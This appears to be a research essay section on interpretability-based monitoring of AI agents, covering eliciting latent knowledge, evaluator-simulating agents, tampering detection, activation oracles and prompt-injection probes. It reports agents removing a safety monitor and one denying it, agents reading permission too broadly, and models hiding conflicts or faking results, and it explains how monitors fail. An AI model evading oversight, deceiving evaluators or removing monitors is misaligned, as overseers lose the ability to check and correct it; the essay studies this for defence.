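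A reading of "permitted" could also mean that the agent has lost track of a limit. OpenAI has found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A single yes-or-no variable might give the same reading whether the agent believes a rule doesn't apply or has no rule in mind, so the monitor needs a second variable for whether the agent still represents the rule. Agents sometimes represent such limits explicitly. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that during the July 2026 intrusion, some agents asked whether a planned step was within scope and one suggested that they needed permission.

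Permission is also hard to label because it depends on what people meant. Researchers can fit a probe on instructions that clearly allow or forbid an action, but the October cases involved an instruction that the agents interpreted too broadly. Several people would have to label such cases independently, and the probe would have no single right answer to learn where they disagreed. Real cases are also rare, so most alarms would be false even with a good probe, for the same reason as in the earlier calculation.

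Researchers could test whether the agent's belief about permission affected its action by replaying the task in an isolated copy, setting the variable to "not permitted", and seeing whether the agent leaves the safeguard alone or asks the user. If it goes ahead anyway, that belief did not guide its action. If it stops, they should check that it still carries out the steps its instructions plainly allow, because an intervention that made the agent more cautious in general would stop those too.

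Researchers would need many runs to find out whether models single out monitoring. They could write pairs of tasks in which the same instruction might seem to cover a safety monitor in one task and an equally important ordinary component in the other. If "permitted" appeared equally often for both, the agents would seem to read instructions too broadly in general. If it appeared mainly for monitors, that would suggest a tendency to evade oversight, even if every agent sincerely believed it had permission.

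The second agent instead denied having removed the monitor. To tell whether the agent was lying or had forgotten, the overseer would again need a reading from the moment it answered.

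## Whether validated variables help to elicit latent knowledge

A monitor would be most valuable where people cannot check the facts themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named and analysed the general problem of learning what an AI system knows in such cases.

### The guarded diamond

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that uses the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show. A search procedure tries many sequences and chooses one whose forecast people like. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the forecast video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the video looks the same as if the diamond had stayed in place.

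However, the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without working out that a fake would be on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't judge. Researchers call this kind of transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

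Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers match unless the person would be wrong, as when a fake would fool them. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does, because it makes the same mistakes.

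Better labels can rule out only some of the reporters that imitate people. A person operating the vault could stage thefts that fool onlookers and then label those cases correctly. Those labels would rule out a reporter that imitates the onlookers, but not one that imitates a person who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the predictor may still account for some that nobody has learned. Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers probably need to use information beyond the reporter's answers.

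### When the system's concepts don't match ours

A direct translator also needs the predictor to have concepts that can be translated into ours. If people think about where the diamond is and the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translation is easy, because the reporter can search the points for a diamond. But the predictor's concepts may not correspond to ours in any simple way, for example if it models only atoms. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about networks whose internal patterns people would not recognise as concepts at all.

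Mild mismatches occur even in small experiments. For example, Othello-GPT divided discs into "mine" and "yours", and the box-tracking models recorded that "the jar is gone" regardless of which box it was in.

An alignment map is an attempt to directly translate a single concept, so a causally validated variable is a small, tested piece of a direct translator. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the translation may become more complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows. A map flexible enough to capture it might pass the swap test even on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps did. Validation can help developers recognise a good translation, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple one exists.

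### What the impossibility theorem proves

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically. They describe the agent's environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. The quantities are facts about the environment, the agent's decisions, and rewards. An arrow from a quantity to a decision means that the agent has access to that quantity's value when it decides.

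For the vault, let $Y$ be whether the diamond is present, $O$ what the agent observes, and $A$ its answer to a question about the diamond. An evaluator forms a best guess, $E$, and gives the agent a reward of 1 if $A = E$ and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can't observe the diamond directly, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the reward.

An answer is truthful if $A = Y$. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable. In symbols, the answer $a$ is honest if, for every possible value $y'$,

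$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y = a \mid O) \ \ge\ P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y' \mid O)$$

An honest answer can be false, as when a misleading red light fools the robot. But when an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, the honest answer is also the true one. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest agent by rewarding true answers.

The theorem shows why this may fail. Suppose the evaluator is right in every training situation but would be wrong in at least one situation outside training. An agent that aims to give true answers and an agent that aims to match the evaluator would then earn the same rewards throughout training, and developers who see only answers and rewards couldn't tell them apart. If the training method doesn't favor any agent over another when both perform optimally in training, it may produce the agent that aims to match the evaluator. Friedl and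 colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator. It is like the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, it gets more reward for agreeing with them than for telling the truth, so every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator.

The main result relies on several assumptions:

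- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable.
- The evaluator makes a mistake somewhere outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

The first three make the developers' task easier, but even then honesty isn't guaranteed. The last is the most open to challenge, because real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one of them might reliably favour honest agents. The theorem shows only that an indifferent method may produce an evaluation simulator, not how often it would.

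A small experiment shows how uncertain the results of training on behaviour can be. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to simple sums, even when those answers were wrong. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested it with a description of a strict evaluator that was not used in training. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions. But the improvement did not appear in three of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed.

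### Whether reading activations escapes the theorem

The theorem applies to feedback that depends only on behaviour. Two agents that give the same answers may have different activations, so a developer who can read their beliefs has evidence that the theorem does not cover. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

Access to activations is not enough, though. The reporter in the vault has access to everything the predictor computes and can still be a human simulator. A probe is a very small reporter, so it can fail in the same way. If developers fit it to their own labels, a probe for "the diamond is present" and a probe for "a person would think the diamond is present" may score equally well, and then developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

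The risk that a reporter gives what a person would think, instead of what the agent believes, is easier to deal with for validated world-state variables. This is partly because a linear probe is too simple to work out a person's conclusion, so it can track that conclusion only if the network has already computed it. Christiano and colleagues similarly considered penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the model's knowledge directly is simpler than simulating a person. But an agent that works with people will often predict what they believe, so a simple probe could still find the variable for a person's belief instead of the agent's own.

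Reading from an early layer might also help, because a predictor may compute what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to this too. Suppose a thief first disables the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter that answers as early as possible might then base its answer on what people will believe.

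Interventions can show what the agent would do if it represented the diamond as gone while everything else, including the camera image, stayed the same. The agent's ordinary answers and activations cannot show this if the camera image has always matched whether the diamond was there.

### A thousand cases in which two facts agree

The following example is the author's own reasoning, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an agent guards the vault and has two activations. One represents whether the diamond is present, and the other represents whether the camera shows a diamond:

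$$h = (d,\ 3c)$$

Both $d$ and $c$ are +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The camera signal is three times as strong, perhaps because the agent uses it more often. Overseers have 1,000 labelled cases, and the two facts agree in all of them, so the activations in these cases are always $(1, 3)$ or $(-1, -3)$.

A linear probe computes $w_1 d + 3 w_2 c$. Any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ give the right answer in all 1,000 cases. The weights $(1, 0)$ read only the diamond, and $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$ read only the camera. Standard fitting methods prefer small weights, and the smallest that work are $(0.1, 0.3)$. Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a recording, so that $h = (-1, 3)$. The fitted probe gives

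$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 3 = 0.8$$

This is close to 1, the value for "present", so the monitor would miss the theft. Another million labelled cases of the same kind would not change the weights.

An intervention can separate the two facts if some behaviour depends on only one of them. Suppose the agent forecasts the next camera frame, and seals the exits when it represents the diamond as gone. Overseers take a base run with the diamond present and a source run with it absent, then swap one direction at a time.

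| Direction swapped | Activations after the swap | Exits | Forecast of the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | $(-1, 3)$ | sealed | diamond |
| Camera only | $(1, -3)$ | open | empty pedestal |
| Fitted probe's direction | $(-1, -3)$ | sealed | empty pedestal |

Swapping along the fitted probe's direction changes both behaviours, so the probe mixes the two facts. The overseers can then search for a direction that changes the exits but not the forecast. The swap in the first row creates the same activations as the undetected theft, even though no labelled case includes such a theft.

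This works only if the agent's decision about the exits depends on the diamond. If the two facts also agreed throughout the agent's own training, it may have learned to seal the exits whenever the camera shows an empty pedestal. A separating behaviour is likely to exist if the agent has had a reason to tell the facts apart. For example, its training may have rewarded it for recovering stolen diamonds, including some whose theft the camera missed. The predictor in the original example may have a reason too, because a thief's fake screen could later tear and reveal the empty pedestal, and the predictor can forecast that frame only by tracking what is behind the screen.

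The test can also only distinguish between facts that overseers think to compare. A variable for "a careful inspector would find the diamond" might also pass the test in the table. To rule it out, overseers would need to test another behaviour, such as the agent's forecast of whether an inspector will raise the alarm. In cases where the fake would fool the inspector, swapping the diamond variable alone should make the agent seal the exits without changing that forecast.

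### When no behaviour separates the facts

Suppose instead that the fake is perfect and permanent, and that the agent's reward depends only on the video. Then nothing the agent does or forecasts depends on the diamond. The network may never have computed whether the diamond is there, so it would have no latent knowledge to elicit. Or it may contain a direction that represents whether the diamond is there but has no effect on its behaviour. A probe could read that direction, but the overseers could not validate it, because a swap along it would change nothing.

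Without a separating behaviour, the monitor's reading justifies only a weaker claim, such as "either the diamond is present or the camera shows it". The overseers could stage thefts to get labelled cases in which the two facts differ. A few such cases would help more than the original 1,000, but people can stage only tampering they understand. They could also give the agent a new task that depends on the diamond, such as delivering it to a buyer who will test it. But the agent might then form a variable it had not used before, in which case the result would not show what it knew while guarding the vault.

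### Quirky models

Several experiments have tested whether a method that works when people know the answers still works when they don't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model learned to accept a sum in a Bob prompt only if its first digit was one too high.

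Linear probes fitted to the models' activations on Alice's prompts could have learned to predict either the true answer or the model's answer, because the two agree on those prompts. On Bob's prompts, where they differ, probes on middle layers mostly predicted the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

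$$\frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

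They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without decoding the truth. They described the normal pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new readings departed from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, such a detector could indicate that something unusual lay behind an answer, but not whether the diamond was there.

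These results are good evidence that probes don't always learn the wrong one of two facts that agree in training. But Bob's rule often disagreed with the labels on Alice's questions, so the labels ruled out a probe for that rule. This made the test easier in an important way than the vault, where a human simulator's answers would agree with every label. The training method also mattered, since the best probe recovered 76% of the gap after a light form of fine-tuning and 69% after full fine-tuning.

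Probe accuracy also revealed little about which directions the models used. In the harder test, probes based on the difference between two averages recovered 69% of the gap, and probes fitted by logistic regression recovered 68%. Yet changing activations along the difference-of-averages directions affected the models' output much more.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a direct analogue of the vault from short Python programs. Each program creates a list that contains a diamond object, then runs code for a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, all three indicate a diamond after the robber has removed it, because a rock of equal hardness remains and the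 protector has altered the code behind the shine and description measurements.

The researchers trained networks to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to tell real diamonds from false ones. They had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted programs without ground-truth labels. One technique fitted a probe on the trusted programs alone. Another first erased the direction for "all the measurements are positive", hoping that a probe would then have to detect the diamond.

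A third technique used programs in which the measurements disagreed. If one sensor indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something like tampering has probably occurred, even if nobody knows where the diamond is. A probe can learn to recognise these attempts, which fooled only some of the sensors, and may then detect attempts that fool all of them. The overseers in the earlier example could do the same by adding a scale under the pedestal, provided that some thieves fool the camera but not the scale.

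Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how close these techniques came to a probe trained on the true labels. The results on their three other datasets were weaker. One dataset consists of stories about AI systems that have to make a profit, and some of these systems fake their accounts. The tampering probe did best there but was far from perfect, and probes fitted on trusted stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On another dataset, which tested whether techniques could distinguish correct code from code that merely passed its tests, the probing techniques did worse than the baselines. The experiments measured only how well each technique classified examples, so they don't show that the networks used the decoded variables.

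### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can lead a probe to a human simulator's answer, it might be better to use no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). For each question, researchers record activations for one version that ends in "yes" and another that ends in "no". They subtract the average activations of each group so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then look for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise

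$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. If a prompt mentions that a character thinks the answer is "yes", the property "the character agrees" holds for one version and not the other, so it can satisfy the formula as well as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated failures of this kind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The method also needs outside information to determine which end of its direction stands for "true".

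On the quirky models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted it on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, although being able to do so is the main attraction of a method that needs no labels. One advantage was that its probes rarely followed the model's output instead of the truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used harder data to test this method, several others, and probes fitted on easy labelled examples. They added irrelevant features to maths problems in which the task was to choose the correct solution from two. When a character endorsed one of the solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less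 than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In the camera example too, the stronger signal has more influence on the probe.

On a set of political statements, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but almost every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than correctness. When they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed answer, all the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. A monitor with this fault would give a confident reading for facts about which the agent has no belief.

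Easy-to-hard generalisation sometimes worked surprisingly well. A probe fitted only on comparisons of numbers detected malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 in the 8B version. Canavan and colleagues warn that overseers may not notice such failures, because people use these methods where they have no true labels for comparison.

Another method works without labelled data by searching for labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not favour mentions of the sun. A search without labelled data can find a concept that is prominent in the model, but it cannot identify which concept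 the overseer wants. Labels on easy cases can narrow the choice, and interventions can then rule out some of the remaining candidates.

### Models trained to keep secrets

In the experiments so far, researchers looked for the answer to a known question. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One kind gives hints about a secret word. Another obeys an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and a third tailors its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using different tools.

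The most effective tools used only text. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", the model often completed the sentence truthfully. Asking the model to continue the user's side of the conversation also often revealed the secret. These approaches revealed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, even on prompts the models normally refused to answer, but the secret word was harder to extract.

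Tools that read activations also helped, but less. These included sparse autoencoders and a method that translates middle-layer activations into likely next words. They clearly raised the auditor's success when the model was using its secret in an ordinary conversation. They were weaker when the model was asked directly for the secret, because a model can refuse without representing the secret at that moment. The same problem arose with the models that tracked boxes.

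The activation methods looked much better in an early version of the experiment because the narrow fine-tuning had left traces of the secret word throughout the models' activations. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to reduce these traces. Other tests on specially trained models could have the same flaw, and a probe that succeeds on them may be detecting traces of the training.

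The text-based methods succeeded when the researchers knew each secret and could check the auditor's guess, so their success doesn't solve the problem of the diamond. If overseers wrote "The diamond is" and let the guard finish the sentence, they might get its true belief or the answer a person would find convincing, and they couldn't tell which. A validated variable would give them something to compare with that answer. They should read the variable while the guard is deciding whether to seal the exits, because the diamond's location matters to that choice.

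## Whether the methods can move from games to open-ended environments

Board games and mazes came with a complete list of facts about the environment, but many AI agents now work in software repositories, where nobody has such a list. Overseers would have to decide which facts to look for and collect examples where the values of those facts are known. They would also need to test whether a variable fitted in one repository still works in another.

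### Too many variables to test one by one

A seven-by-seven maze has 84 possible connections between neighbouring cells. Testing each one 200 times, as in the maze study, takes 16,800 runs. These runs do not test interactions between edits. Two new passages may together open a shorter route that neither opens alone, so a network could handle each edit correctly and still fail on both at once. Testing each of the 3,486 pairs of connections 200 times would take 697,200 runs.

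A repository has far more variables to track than a game. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 2,000 files and overseers care about five yes-or-no facts for each, such as whether the agent has changed the file and whether another copy exists. That makes 10,000 variables and about 50 million pairs of variables. The agent also creates and deletes files as it works, so the list of variables keeps changing.

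Researchers can reduce the work by testing a random sample of pairs. Asiaee's simple formula requires 738 swaps for a 5-point margin, however many pairs there are. But edits with an average success rate of 95% in the maze could still fail every time on 174 of its pairs.

Testing kinds of fact would be better than testing individual facts. Feng and colleagues' propositional probes already work this way, so "Alice lives in Laos" and "Bob lives in Laos" don't need separate probes. A repository monitor could similarly use one probe for "has no other copy" and a binding mechanism to identify the file. Researchers would then test five probes and one mechanism on a sample of files. The binding mechanism is the weak point, since the bindings were already unclear with three people.

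An agent probably represents far fewer than 10,000 of these facts at any moment, since language models seem to compute some facts only when a question or decision requires them. A monitor could therefore check the agent's beliefs about a file only when the agent is about to change it.

### Finding variables that nobody has listed

Overseers may also fail to think of a fact that matters. Sparse autoencoders can propose candidates, because they need no labels. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

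$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $a_j$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not people can understand the directions. A person or another model then has to read the texts on which a direction is most active and label it. The usual check is whether the label predicts where the direction will be active in new text. A label can pass that check even if it describes something that merely accompanies the real feature.

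Interventions are a stronger test. Šekrst and Geld take their benchmark from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Claude itself gave the changed answer, although the features came from a second network that imitates it. Each prompt took a lot of human effort, and a large model has millions of features, so nobody can test every label this way.

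Sparse autoencoders also miss some of what a model represents. If no feature for "this is the only copy" appears, the agent may still represent that fact, perhaps through concepts that don't match ours.

### Asking a second model about the activations

Activation oracles let an overseer ask a question instead of searching a dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. To ask about the robot's lock, researchers would record the robot's activation vector $v$ and write a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder token and the question "Is the door locked?" After the oracle's second layer, they would add $v$ to the placeholder's own activations $h$:

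$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as $h$. The oracle then answers in words, which it learns to do from about a million examples. These include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after a given activation. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

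Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models from the previous section. The oracles found the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. But these tests included no intervention to check whether the models used the information the oracles reported.

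An oracle can also answer correctly without detecting what the model believes. It has learned to reconstruct nearby text from activations, so it may recover the text and answer from that, as anyone who read the transcript could. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, call this text inversion and designed a test that rules it out. They gave a model two versions of each problem, one with a necessary fact and one without it. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning in both versions. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. A monitor needs to detect such differences, because a robot may write "going to the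 door" whether or not it believes the door is locked.

The oracle did better when the researchers changed the activations directly. They pushed a model towards talking like a pirate, but so slightly that its text hardly changed. A language model given the text did not detect the push, but the oracle did. The oracle's answers therefore depend to some extent on the activations, but an answer such as "the door is locked" would still need the swap test.

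Oracles have improved since then. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote training questions that are hard to answer from nearby text and supplied activations from several layers. These and smaller changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The researchers also reduced invented answers by sampling ten answers and keeping only the cases where at least eight agreed. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the cases kept, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

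A probe still seems the better choice for a fact already on the list, because Bauer and colleagues' oracles consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes even with extra training on narrow tasks. An oracle's failure to mention a fact is also weak evidence that the fact is missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

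### Descriptions without a question

With an oracle, the overseer still has to think of a question. Natural language autoencoders produce a description without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy writes a short description $z$ of an activation vector $h$, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction $R(z)$. Training reduces the error

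$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One of their cases shows how such descriptions could help monitor an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve a sum with the answer 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and had relied on that answer. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this. Few overseers would have listed in advance a variable for whether the model trusts its own answer over the tool's.

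Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by editing them and using the edits to change Claude's activations. At the end of a line of verse, the description indicated that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the words that went with it, and converted both versions back into vectors. Pushing Claude's activations along the difference between the two vectors changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a push that made Claude choose odd numbers more often than a random push did. Šekrst and Geld object that the push might have changed a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards one kind of output, any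 of which would produce the same result. Researchers would need several tasks to tell these apart, as they did for the robot's belief and its plan.

Many details in the descriptions are invented. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the text the model had read or had no support in it. The descriptions still often got the general topic right, since another language model using them answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text correctly. Some unsupported claims may also correctly report something the model has inferred, but a monitor that treated every claim as true would raise alarms constantly. More training may not help, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues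 found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Another test measured whether these tools help predict behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a strong language model to predict which edits would matter. None of the tools tested (sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders) improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. The tools' descriptions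 often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

Predicting the effect of an edit is harder than reading what an agent takes to be true, so this result doesn't rule out using the descriptions for monitoring. It suggests treating each description as a hypothesis. Given a description in which the agent thinks it is working on a test copy, researchers can build pairs of tasks that differ in whether this is true, fit a probe, and run the swap test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend using the descriptions to generate ideas and slower methods to check them.

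### Where labels could come from

Outside games, overseers have three main sources of examples with known values.

| Source | What it can label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator's stored state | where each object is, whether the fridge is open | anything its designers didn't include |
| The agent's tool log | what the agent has read and done | changes since the agent last looked |
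| Snapshots of an instrumented sandbox | files, permissions, running programs, test results | what people meant or would approve of |

Text games are a natural next step, because the agent acts in ordinary language while the simulator keeps a complete record. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent in two of these games: ALFWorld, the household simulation, and ScienceWorld, where the tasks resemble school science experiments. But the labels recorded whether each step put the agent on course to succeed, not the state of the game. The researchers estimated this by sampling many possible continuations of the run.

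The probes were right 83% to 100% of the time on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, depending on the step and layer, and 60% to 95% of the time in ALFWorld. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy at the tenth step was 50% at one layer and 100% at the three others shown, which suggests there were very few test cases. Pushing the agent's activations towards "success" at the third step raised its accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three methods that use more resources.

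These labels leave out the information a monitor would need. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent got stuck in a loop because it wrongly believed it was holding a thermometer. A probe for success could at best indicate that the run was going badly, while a variable for "I am holding the thermometer" could show why. The game already stores whether the agent is holding it, so researchers could label the same kind of activations with the game's state and run the swap test on them.

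In a software sandbox, researchers can take a snapshot of every file after each step. To separate the agent's belief from the truth, they could change a file after the agent has read it. The snapshot would then contain the new version, while the log would show that the agent had seen only the old one. A probe that reads the agent's belief should report the old version until the agent reads the file again. The misleading red light in the robot's rooms serves the same purpose, and a program could set up thousands of such cases.

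### Agent probes that learned the conversation

Even with correct labels, a probe may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. The clearest evidence for agents comes from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that detect these instructions in AgentDojo, a sandbox that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Kale and Vishwanath placed the injections themselves, so the labels were exact.

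The standard test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in their position in the conversation and in the amount of text they follow. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers about position and length, without activations. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, not far below the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

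They then built two kinds of harder comparison. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added both kinds to the training data, labeled "no injection". The table gives the median share of cases that each probe flagged across six models.

| Case | Known applications: standard data | Known applications: matched data | New applications: standard data | New applications: matched data |
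|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The first three rows are false alarms, and the last is a real attack. The better training data removed most of the false alarms, even in new applications. But in those applications, the improved probe also missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. Its scores were lower there overall, so a threshold that suited the training applications was too high. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the improved probe caught 74%. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the standard probe caught 80% and the improved probe 82%. Which probe is better therefore depends partly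 on how overseers set the threshold.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion about a model that reads screenshots of web pages. Their probe for malicious banners had an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced each banner with one of the same size, position and colour that contained gibberish, a harmless instruction or no text. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, they could not rule out that the probe was guessing. There were only 20 test cases, so the probe may still have responded somewhat to the meaning of the words, but most of its near-perfect score could have come from detecting whether a banner was present.

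For injections in text, a classifier fitted to four numbers about the step and the length of the prompt scored 1.000, while the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which a deployed monitor would not have. The classifier is therefore not a practical alternative to the probes, but its perfect score shows a flaw in the test data.

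They propose that anyone who reports a near-perfect probe should also report three things:

- how well a simple classifier does on features such as position and length;
- how well the probe separates real cases from harmless ones that match them in everything but meaning;
- how uncertain the score is when one resamples whole runs, because the steps within a run are not independent.

A probe that fails these checks may still distinguish the tested attacks from the tested clean pages, but its developers should not claim it detects malicious content. Li and colleagues call the protocol a candidate because they chose the checks after seeing the high score and tried them on one model.

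A lock variable could go wrong in the same way. If the robot usually learns that a door is locked from a failed push late in a run, a probe could learn to recognise late steps instead of locked doors. Each room with a locked door should therefore be paired with one where the door is unlocked but the instructions and number of steps are the same. The swap test also helps, because swapping a direction for "late in the run" should not send the robot to fetch the key. But a variable that passes both tests in 20 buildings can still fail in the next, so overseers also need to test on buildings kept entirely out of the training data.

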